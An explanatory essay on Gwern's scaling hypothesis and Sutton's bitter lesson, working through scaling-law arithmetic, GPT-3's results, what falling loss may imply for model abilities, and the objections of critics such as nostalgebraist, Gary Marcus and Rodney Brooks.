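# Gwern's scaling hypothesis and the bitter lesson as a guide to AI research

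## Sutton's bitter lesson, GPT-3 and scaling laws

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when developers train them at large enough scale. A neural network is a program built from many simple units, with adjustable numbers on the connections between them. "Scale" means the size of the network and the amount of data and calculation used to train it. The best-known statement of the idea is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer on AI, statistics and psychology. Gwern wrote it in the months after the AI company OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and has revised it since. The idea is older, and Gwern credits it to a few pioneers of neural network research whom most of their colleagues ignored.

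Gwern also meant the essay as practical advice. Every laboratory has to bet money, time or computers on a line of research before anyone knows whether it will succeed. If the scaling hypothesis is true, many respectable bets were bad ones. This part of Gwern's argument draws on a shorter essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a program by trial, error and reward).

### The bitter lesson

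Sutton (2019) posted the essay *The Bitter Lesson* in March of that year. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. This is mostly because the cost of a calculation has fallen exponentially for decades. If it halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much calculation after ten years and about a thousand times as much after twenty.

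Most researchers work as though the computing power available to them will never grow. Under that assumption, the obvious way to improve a program is to build human expertise into it, and this works for a while. Then computation gets cheaper, and a cruder program that can use more of it performs better. The program with built-in expertise is often too complicated to benefit from the extra computation. Sutton grants that the two approaches could coexist in principle, but in practice time spent on one is unavailable for the other, and people grow attached to the one they chose.

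Sutton draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, but learning mattered just as much. Go programs played against themselves and learned from the results how to evaluate positions. In the 1970s the US military research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition, where some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical programs that used much less of this knowledge and much more computation. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges, cylinders or other features they had designed. Modern networks build in little more than convolution (applying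 the same small filter all over an image) and a few invariances, and they perform much better.

Sutton's chess example involved more human knowledge than he suggests. In his notes on the essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second but judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file blocked by a pawn, provided the pawn had a chance to capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's engineers thought this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. DeepMind's AlphaZero, developed two decades later, is a cleaner example because it started from the rules alone and taught itself chess through self-play. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program that used the same approach in 1997.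 This makes the lesson hard to use for choosing a project, because a laboratory needs to know whether Sutton's claim that general methods win "ultimately" means in five years or a hundred.

Sutton argues that two kinds of method keep improving however much computation they get: search, which tries many possibilities and compares them, and learning, which adjusts a program using data or experience. He thinks researchers should build in these methods rather than their own theories of space, objects or symmetry, because the world is endlessly complicated and nobody will ever finish describing it. He wants systems that can "discover like we can", not systems that contain what people have already discovered. The essay doesn't forecast when this might lead to human-level intelligence or mention large language models, which soon became its most famous illustration.

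### Loss, compute and GPT-3

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it does this across a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers in the network, called parameters, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters.

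Loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log *p*

Suppose the model gave the right token a probability of 1/4. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 2 bits, because 1/4 is 1/2 × 1/2. With natural logarithms, the same loss is 1.39 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so figures in the two units have to be converted before they can be compared. The loss is zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1, and almost 10 bits if it gave it a probability of one in a thousand. A model's loss is the average over all the tokens in some text that developers kept out of its training. For comparison, a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the size OpenAI was using at the time, would have a loss of 10.8 nats.

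Some researchers prefer to quote perplexity, which undoes the logarithm. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's own figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham used those figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

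Compute is the total number of calculations that go into training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, make the prediction, and about four more work out how to correct it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. That gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them. GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, had nearly the same design but 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was 117 times larger.

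GPT-3's behaviour was startling in 2020. Developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which meant collecting thousands of labelled examples and adjusting the model's parameters again. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could perform tasks with its parameters unchanged. The task went into the prompt, typically with 10 to 100 worked examples, and the model continued the text. If a prompt lists several English sentences with their French translations and ends with a new English sentence, the most likely continuation is its French translation. This is called in-context learning, or more broadly meta-learning (learning how to learn). GPT-3 wasn't designed to do this, but acquired the ability by learning to predict text.

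On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The best earlier system, a fine-tuned model that could look things up in a store of documents, scored 68.0%. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-3 reached 86.4%, compared with a previous record of 68.0%. Putting the LAMBADA task into a fill-in-the-blank format with examples cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised GPT-3's by 10%.

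GPT-3 did little better than chance when asked whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. Brown and colleagues also could not tell how much the model was learning new tasks from its prompt and how much it was recognising tasks from its training text. They thought this varied by task, and that the model probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt but must have learned French in pretraining.

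### The scaling law

OpenAI had reason to expect that a model of this size would keep improving. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported on a large number of smaller models, from 768 parameters up to 1.5 billion, which they had trained on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When a model had enough data and training time, its loss depended on its size in a very regular way:

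*L* = (*N*c / *N*)^0.076

Here *L* is the loss in nats, *N* is the number of parameters, and *N*c is a constant (about 8.8 × 10¹³) that depends on how one splits text into tokens. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log *L* = 0.076 log *N*c − 0.076 log *N*, so on a graph with logarithmic axes the models fall on a straight line that slopes gently downwards and is easy to extend. A fitted curve like this, which relates loss to parameters, data or compute, is called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found similar lines for data and compute, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

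The loss falls slowly with scale. Doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute, if the trend holds that far. The shape of the network hardly mattered, which was encouraging for anyone who hoped that size could substitute for clever design. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

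Brown and colleagues tested the scaling trend by training eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. The trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only a slight departure.

Kaplan and colleagues knew that it could not continue for ever. Human text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring its loss to zero. Their own equations also began to contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, and within months GPT-3 had used about a third of that compute. Nor did they have a theory of why the lines are straight, which made it hard to know when to trust them. (Later researchers corrected their recipe for dividing compute between bigger models and more data.)

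### Which methods win, how loss falls, and what it brings

Sutton's lesson is about which methods succeed, the scaling law describes how predictably loss falls, and Gwern's hypothesis is that falling loss brings general intelligence. People often treat the three as a single idea, and then take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

Sutton could be right even if loss did not fall along a predictable line. He only ranks methods, and the ranking could hold if progress came in sudden jumps, with long flat stretches until somebody found a better general method. The history he cites looks a little like this. In speech recognition, hidden Markov models (the statistical method that won in the 1970s) beat hand-built phonetics, and then deep neural networks beat hidden Markov models. A laboratory that had spent everything on an ever larger hidden Markov model would have followed the bitter lesson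 and still fallen behind.

Even if the scaling law also holds for as far as anyone can afford to go, Gwern could still be wrong. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a model might keep lowering it by learning more names, facts and turns of phrase while its reasoning stayed poor. Each halving of loss also takes a million times more compute, so the loss required for general intelligence might be too expensive for anyone to reach. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to investigate whether lower loss leads to better performance on language tasks that people care about.

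Brown and colleagues supplied some of that evidence, since most of their benchmark scores rose as loss fell. But they expected that scaling pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", because the training objective weights every token equally, a useful assistant has to pursue goals as well as make predictions, and a model that has only read text lacks experience of the physical world. They suggested adding images, human judgements of quality and reinforcement learning. Developers have since adopted human judgements and reinforcement learning in post-training, which teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason and act.

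This was much more cautious than Gwern's reading of the same results. Gwern holds that a network which keeps getting better at predicting text must eventually acquire reasoning and an understanding of the world, because at some point nothing else will lower its loss. On that view, each drop in loss along Kaplan's line brings some intelligence, though Gwern admitted in 2020 to not knowing which abilities would appear at which loss, or of anyone who did.

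## The case for scaling: why larger models should gain abilities, and which research to back

A falling loss shows only that a model predicts the next token better. To argue that better prediction leads to intelligence, *The Scaling Hypothesis* proposes an explanation of what happens inside a large network during training and argues about what a text predictor still has to learn after it has learned the easy patterns.

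### Memorising and generalising

Gwern starts from the "blessings of scale", the claim that neural networks become more stable in training, more general and more capable as the networks, their datasets and their problems grow. Researchers are used to the opposite, a method that works on a small problem and fails on a large one. One of Gwern's examples is CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. A program trained on hundreds of levels learns each one separately and gets worse at the others, but one trained on thousands begins to cope with levels it has never seen.

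Gwern argues that a big network contains a vast number of sub-models, each a different way of fitting the data. Many of them fit chance features of the training examples, but these errors average out, so the network as a whole tends towards simple solutions. However, Gwern also writes that "neural nets are lazy". Sub-models that memorise examples or rely on superficial patterns are the quickest to learn, and if the network is small or the data limited, training ends before anything better replaces them.

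Take addition. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums as a lookup table in the space it would need for a general procedure, so on a small dataset it memorises. But the table has to grow with the number of different sums. There are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000 and ten billion ways to add two numbers below 100,000, while the procedure stays the same size. With enough varied examples, the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums correctly is one that actually adds. Gwern thinks the switch may be sudden. (The passage cites work from 2021, so Gwern revised at least part of it after the essay first appeared.)

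Gwern explains meta-learning in the same way. Internet text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning each one separately is harder than learning how to pick up a task from its context. Gwern guesses that GPT-2 was too small to do this or was not trained for long enough. Brown and colleagues found, consistent with this explanation, that across 42 benchmarks, scores with worked examples in the prompt rose faster with model size than scores without them. Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher whom Gwern quotes, was surprised that meta-learning appeared in reinforcement learning whatever architecture his team used.

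All this is conjecture, which Gwern pieced together from several unsettled theories of neural networks, and the essay has no direct evidence of an adding sub-model inside GPT-3. An experiment from the same year complicates it. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of different sizes on computer-generated mathematics problems and tested them on harder ones. The larger models did better, but models that were equally good at problems of the original difficulty were about equally good at the harder ones, whatever their size. In this experiment, then, size helped by lowering the loss and did not otherwise make general solutions more likely. The case for scaling therefore depends mostly on Gwern's other argument, about what a low loss requires.

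### The argument from prediction

What people write depends on logic, cause and effect, history and the behaviour of objects. A model that keeps improving its predictions will eventually learn the easy regularities in text, leaving only the hard ones. Gwern illustrates this with a series of successively lower losses, measured in bits per character (not per token). The figures are rough and come from watching small character-level networks train.

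| Loss, bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every possible byte is equally likely |
| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3–4 | Spelling, punctuation, plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur together |
| About 2 | Sentences that make sense |
| 1–2 | A few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | Prediction as good as a person's |

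Learning the letter frequencies takes the model from 8 bits per character to 5 so quickly that a researcher might not notice. After that, the model has to learn much more to reduce its loss by much less. Consider the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that knows nothing about names and gender has to guess between "he" and "she" with equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, within Gwern's estimate of under 0.02. Any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun, even though it barely changes the average loss. Gwern estimates that calling a character alive, and then dead ten sentences later, adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

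Gwern concludes that "the last bits are deepest". A 1996 program that only counted sequences of characters reached 1.46 bits per character. In 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter and estimated English at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. So everything people know about language and the world, beyond what counting can capture, improves prediction by less than one bit per character. Gwern compares this to ordinary life, where nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea and people differ mainly in rare decisions, but a single bad one can put someone in prison.

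Henighan and colleagues found something similar in images. As their image models grew, the loss levelled off near a floor. But when they fine-tuned the models to recognise what was in a picture, performance kept improving steadily with size. Henighan and colleagues suggested that much of the meaning may lie in the "last few bits" of loss near that floor.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) gives part of the ladder a mathematical form. It starts from *H*ₙ, the uncertainty about the next token given the previous *n* tokens. *H*ₙ shrinks as *n* grows, and the theory assumes that it follows a power law down to a floor. The loss then splits into contributions from increasingly distant text, and a model improves as it learns to use longer stretches. This agrees with Gwern that the later gains depend on long-range connections. The theory doesn't settle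 whether a model that uses distant text also understands it.

The human level at the bottom of the ladder is the weakest part, because people are bad at predicting text. Gwern asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted every string of text as well as a person does. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess each next token in passages of web text. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every one of them, and those who practised for about five hours did no better than the rest. Tokens are an awkward unit for people, and the gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. But people also did worse than small models in a second experiment, which estimated their perplexity.

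Those small models could not reason like a person. They could predict text better than people on average by knowing, for instance, how common various rare names are, and still fail on the passages that take thought. Gwern's argument depends on a model matching people on every string, which an average cannot show. Eliminating the last bits of prediction error may well require understanding, but a model can pass the human average well before that.

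Averaging may also explain why measured loss curves are smooth, when one might expect a kink as a network switches suddenly from memorising sums to adding. In 2021 Gwern suggested that the overall curve is made up of hundreds or thousands of S-shaped ones, each flat, then steep, then flat again. Their steep parts come at different scales, so they average out. A model could go from guessing pronouns to always getting them right, and the total loss would barely change. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar point by analogy with the economy, whose overall growth is smooth and doesn't show which technologies are behind it. If this is right, abilities can appear suddenly while the loss curve stays smooth, but nobody can predict them from the curve.

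### Extrapolating the loss

The essay does use the curve to forecast the loss itself. Brown and colleagues had fitted this formula to GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, with *C* in petaflop/s-days:

*L* = 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048)

The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, and 1.24, or 28% less, for 1,000 times as much. Gwern guessed that a person's loss would be half of GPT-3's, or about 0.86, and calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to reach it. That would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a given level of performance kept halving every 16 months, it would fall to around $1 billion by 2038. Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible, but it was one of very few attempts at the time to quantify how far models were from human performance.

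The essay mixes its units, however. It gives GPT-2 a loss of about 3.3 and concludes that GPT-3 "halved that loss". The 3.3 comes from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, and log₂ 10 is 3.32, so the figure is in bits. The formula is in nats. Henighan and colleagues list the same law as (*C* / 3.47 × 10⁸)^(−0.048), which multiplies out to 2.57 × *C*^(−0.048), and they state that the loss is in nats per token. In nats, GPT-2's loss is ln 10, or 2.30. Kaplan and colleagues' law for model size gives the same 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The fall from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was therefore from 2.30 to 1.73, about 25%. (Even this is approximate, because OpenAI may not have measured both models on the same text.)

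The correction helps Gwern's case. He asks what another reduction of 30% or so could bring, if halving the loss brought meta-learning. In consistent units, the loss had fallen by only 25% when meta-learning appeared, and the next thousandfold increase in compute was expected to cut it by slightly more than that.

It does not help with the estimate of human level. OpenAI's web text had about 4.3 characters per token, according to Kaplan and colleagues, so the ladder's 0.7 bits per character is roughly 2.1 nats per token. GPT-3's loss was already lower, at 1.73. The essay's other estimate of human level, 0.86 nats per token, is about 0.29 bits per character, less than half the ladder's value. Some kinds of text are easier to predict than others, but that is a large discrepancy between two estimates of the same thing.

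The assumption that GPT-3 had twice a person's error also has little support. Gwern relied on a human perplexity of 12 on one benchmark and of 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, and warned that the first was "highly extrapolated". Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings for some weak language models and extended it far beyond those models. OpenAI had published the LAMBADA figure without a source. The factor of 2.2 million is best read as illustrating how slowly the loss falls.

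The loss may not be able to fall that far, because real text has a floor that the formula leaves out. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down by a loss of about 1.7 nats per token, and they speculated that this might be the true unpredictability of text. GPT-3's loss was already close to that level. If they were right, no model could reach 1.24. Henighan and colleagues could estimate a floor for images and video, but not for language, even with GPT-3's results. In October 2025, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* still described the reason for the power law as unclear.

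### A rule for choosing research

Gwern distinguishes two versions of the scaling hypothesis. In the strong version, researchers need to find only one scalable architecture, such as the self-attention used in GPT-3. They can then train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on a large amount of varied data. Gwern compares this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. In the weak version, general intelligence needs many parts, such as memory, exploration and planning. Each part will scale, but researchers have to invent them one at a time and fit them together.

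A laboratory that accepts the strong version should prefer simple architectures that can use more compute, and should judge a method by how it improves with scale, because its score at a small scale can be misleading. Suppose a carefully engineered method starts with a loss of 3.0, which falls by 5% with every tenfold increase in compute, while a cruder method starts at 3.6 and its loss falls by 11%. The engineered method is still ahead at 100 times the compute, but by 1,000 times the cruder method has overtaken it, and the gap then widens. A laboratory that compared them only at a small scale would choose the wrong method even if it ran the experiment correctly.

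Kaplan and colleagues made a real comparison of this kind by training LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, alongside transformers, the type used in GPT-3. The LSTMs did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, so a test on short passages would have missed the difference. This result supports Gwern's rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that older recurrent networks "probably would've worked" too, at greater expense. Someone also had to invent the transformer before anyone could scale it, and the rule doesn't cover how to invent new architectures.

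Gwern also distrusts research programmes that aim to get the same abilities from small models, arguing that it is easier to make something efficient after it exists. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, and they learn from their mistakes. When OpenAI retrained its program for the video game Dota 2, using lessons it could only have learned from the first attempt, the new version needed 20% as much training and won 98% of its games against the old one. One large model can also replace hundreds of specialised ones, each of which would need its own dataset and researchers. Gwern put GPT-3's training cost at about $5 million and thought that models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little compared with the cost of large physics projects.

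Small experiments like those of Kaplan and colleagues are still useful under this rule. Gwern objects to treating the small model as the goal, and is scathing about academics who did so.

### The laboratories in 2020

The essay began as an item in Gwern's newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) and over the following months became a judgement about which organisations would act on GPT-3.

OpenAI came out best. Gwern saw it as a startup betting on a secret, that the scaling hypothesis is true. It would apply simple algorithms to large, simple networks and use the results to raise money for more compute. This was why it had changed from a pure nonprofit into one that owned a company open to investors.

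Gwern thought DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, held the weak scaling hypothesis. It was reconstructing the mammalian brain module by module, with neuroscience as a guide, and expected to need another decade or two. It would spend heavily once it had a design that scaled, as it did with AlphaZero, but it would not "bet the company" on an idea like GPT-3. Gwern thought Google Brain, a separate research group at Google, was too practical and short-term. It had built very large models that needed less computation for their size because they used only part of the network for each input, but it had done so mostly because they might improve Google Translate. In his view, both groups had the hardware, money and people to match GPT-3 but lacked "the courage of their convictions". On 26 October 2020 Gwern noted that nobody had yet published a comparable model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG,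 which had 17 billion parameters, a tenth as many as GPT-3.

Gwern had no inside information, and inferred what these laboratories believed from their publications and from researchers' disdainful tweets about scaling. This method would have missed a large model that Google kept private. The essay also suggests that OpenAI may have been bold because it could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, and so had little to lose if scaling failed, whereas DeepMind had secure funding and a programme that was producing results. The two might therefore have behaved as they did even if they had agreed on how likely the scaling hypothesis was to be true.

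### Gwern's doubts

The argument from prediction had not always convinced Gwern. It was "logically impeccable" but felt like a magic trick. Computer scientists already knew of algorithms that would solve AI in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe to run, and prediction might have been just as impractical. Subtle reasoning might leave so faint a trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. The architecture might be incapable of abstraction at any size. Or a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

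GPT-3's results changed Gwern's mind. Based on several earlier large models, Gwern had expected the curves to be bending by about 100 billion parameters, but they were not bending at 175 billion. This is good evidence that the obstacles did not stop progress at GPT-3's size, but weaker evidence about the next thousandfold increase, because a shortage of text, for example, would only affect later models.

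Gwern could not say which abilities models with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters would have, and noted in December 2020 that almost no researcher had been willing to go on record with a prediction. The essay's closest attempt was a guess, from eyeballing the graphs, that models would solve many benchmarks like WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about ambiguous pronouns, by the time they reached ten trillion parameters.

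Some philosophers see this as a defect in the hypothesis itself. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, use "weak" for the claim that error falls as a power law of compute, and "strong" for the claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as error falls. (Gwern uses the two terms differently, to distinguish how many parts researchers have to invent.) They argue that experiments can refute the weak claim but not the strong one, because the strong claim never specifies which abilities will appear or when. This is a fair objection to the hypothesis as a forecasting tool, though a long run of falling error with no new abilities would still count heavily against the hypothesis.

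## The case against: academic sceptics, Sutton's objection and "scale is all you need"

### Gwern's charge against the experts

Gwern had a low opinion of the experts who dismissed scaling. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes eminent researchers in the mid-2010s explaining in measured tones why deep learning was overhyped and why brute force could not work. They were wrong, and Gwern knew of few who had admitted it or asked themselves why. They also hadn't named a task, a number or a date that would change their minds. Gwern compares their dismissals to a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to worry about an atomic bomb, when Britain had already started work on one.

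The charge extends to AI risk. Gwern thinks researchers reassure the public in order to stay respectable, and would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis were true. If so, their reassurances are not evidence either way. By Bayes' rule, a statement is evidence about a hypothesis only if people are more or less likely to make it when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Someone who dismisses the reassurances therefore loses a reason to doubt the scaling hypothesis but doesn't gain a reason to believe it.

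The advocates' own record was mixed. Gwern asks whether anyone had quantitatively predicted where GPT-3's abilities would appear, and answers "Not that I know of". Gwern also admits to having been highly sceptical of scaling's advocates after becoming interested in AI in 2004. In the essay's abstract, Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, but wrote in a note added in October 2025 that roughly such a race had taken place. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did make a checkable forecast in 2016. He said that deep learning would be better than radiologists at reading scans within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, it had not replaced a single radiologist by March 2022. The advocates did have the scaling law, which forecast GPT-3's loss quite well.

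So Gwern had good reason to distrust confident dismissals. But that doesn't make the critics' arguments wrong, because someone who has never made a forecast can still find a gap in an argument.

### Does a lower loss make a model smarter?

One critic, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), was an enthusiast who worked in machine learning and ran a chatbot based on GPT-2. Within days of GPT-3's announcement, nostalgebraist published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, arguing that the model was just a bigger GPT-2 and that everyone already knew bigger was better. The experiments also seemed badly thought out to nostalgebraist. OpenAI had shown the model 50 solved sums before asking it to do another, but a model that can add shouldn't need 50 examples, and nostalgebraist found it hard to see what the fiftieth could teach it.

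Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter on the post, replied that OpenAI had predicted with GPT-2 that larger versions would have more impressive and general abilities, and had now confirmed the prediction. nostalgebraist agreed that the trend had continued on average, but pointed out that scores on many individual benchmarks had levelled off by 175 billion parameters or were too noisy to show a trend. Another commenter read some of the same noisy graphs as showing abilities that appeared suddenly.

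A more careful version of the objection followed in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft that nostalgebraist wrote in July and published in November. It divides the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding compute and data.
2. The loss might keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities.
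4. The loss falls fast enough, at a price people can pay, to make models noticeably smarter.

nostalgebraist accepts the first three steps and rejects the fourth. If a noticeable gain in intelligence takes ten times more compute, somebody will pay for it. If it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times more, nobody can. Gwern's own claim that the last bits are the deepest makes this worse, since the most important abilities might depend on a sliver of loss too small for anyone to measure.

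The main evidence for the fourth step was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, but nostalgebraist thought prompts were a poor way to tell. A mouse that knows the way through a maze has a reason to show it if there is food at the end. A language model only continues a text, and many of the writers it learned from were ignorant or careless, so it may answer badly even when it could do better. Fine-tuning is a fairer test because it shows the model exactly what the tester wants. On most of OpenAI's benchmarks, prompted GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is about 500 times smaller. Either the prompts had hidden most of GPT-3's ability, or the extra size had added very little.

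Larger models are also better at guessing what a prompt is asking for, and a benchmark score doesn't separate this from skill at the task. Another pseudonymous researcher, janus, found that without examples of French-to-English translation, GPT-3 often failed to attempt one and might write more French instead. When it did attempt a translation, it seemed to do about as well as it did with examples, which suggests that the examples had helped by making the task clear to a model that could already translate.

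nostalgebraist expected future models to be very useful but "banal", with the same kinds of failure at longer intervals. GPT-3 had produced a summary of a Harry Potter film in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up in the hospital wing. GPT-4 would do this sort of thing less often, but it would still do it.

In a comment on the draft, janus gave what is probably the best reply. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9¹⁰⁰). At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Smooth gains in reliability can therefore take a model from useless to dependable on long tasks. nostalgebraist had not considered this, and answered that writing fluent text also takes many steps, yet fluency had improved gradually. The effect appears only while reliability is in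 the right range. Even so, janus's reply is compatible with nearly everything nostalgebraist says about how models improve, and it still explains how new abilities can appear.

Gwern's charge doesn't fit this critic, who made forecasts in writing and corrected mistakes in public. In one note in the draft, the critic withdraws the claim that nobody knew how to test GPT models fairly. In another, the critic admits to having written the passage on gradual improvement without knowing about BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks whose early results included sudden jumps at around 100 billion parameters.

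### Prediction and comprehension

Marcus made the best-known case against scaling in his 2022 *Nautilus* essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had after several decades. He also objected that they measure how well a model predicts words, not the "genuine comprehension" that AI needs. He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and suggested that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns. He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbols, explicit rules and variables like those in algebra or ordinary software. In a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map each time, a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep learning entry by three to one.

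Marcus told Communications of the ACM that advocates usually answered that they had scaling laws and would just get more data. That is a poor answer to someone who doubts that the laws will last. But Marcus's comparison with Moore's law doesn't help him much either, because Moore's law was also only an observation, and it held for its first few decades.

Gwern has a better answer on comprehension. He argues that sufficiently good prediction requires it, and that a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks it, because sampling can show that a model knows something but not that it doesn't. For example, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone with a bad cold who absent-mindedly adds grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and is very thirsty. GPT-3 continued that you drink it and are now dead. Marcus took this as a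 failure to understand juice. But a story that dwells on a drink the character can't smell sounds like the start of a poisoning, so the ending may be a reasonable prediction of the text, even though it would be terrible advice. This defence of GPT-3's knowledge makes the model look less useful, since people who ask a question usually want the advice.

Gwern also accused Marcus of moving the goalposts by preparing excuses for why tests like WinoGrande had never measured common sense. The psychologist Steven Pinker defended Marcus and Davis on this point in a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, arguing that it made no sense to fix one benchmark for an empirical question forever, because scientists need more sensitive tests as they learn more. His argument is fair, provided the critic says in advance what passing the new test would show.

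Marcus did revisit his essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, where he went through its claims one at a time and granted that scaling had "undeniably helped". Nearly three years after the essay, he said a key claim of it was that pure scaling, which adds data and compute to existing language models, would not lead to general intelligence. That claim is much safer than the suggestion that diminishing returns may already have arrived, because no improvement short of general intelligence could refute it, so Gwern's complaint seems partly justified here.

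### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to the bitter lesson itself in *A Better Lesson* (2019), published within a week of Sutton's essay. He argues mainly that successful learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, which has only moved into designing the systems and preparing their data. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in an image. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and they collect and label the examples. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeds without built-in knowledge.

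Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in most kinds of light. Engineers could build this ability in, or they could assemble enough labelled images to teach it. He thinks the second option puts in just as much human knowledge as the first. He also complains that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks.

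GPT-3 weakens part of this objection. It learned from text that nobody had labelled for the purpose, and the same design handled translation, arithmetic and trivia. Sutton has also made clear that he didn't mean to exclude ingenuity. He told the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that AI needs "fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation. This reading allows convolution but rules out a handwritten theory of what dogs look like. The distinction is blurry, though, because convolution also relies on a fact about images.

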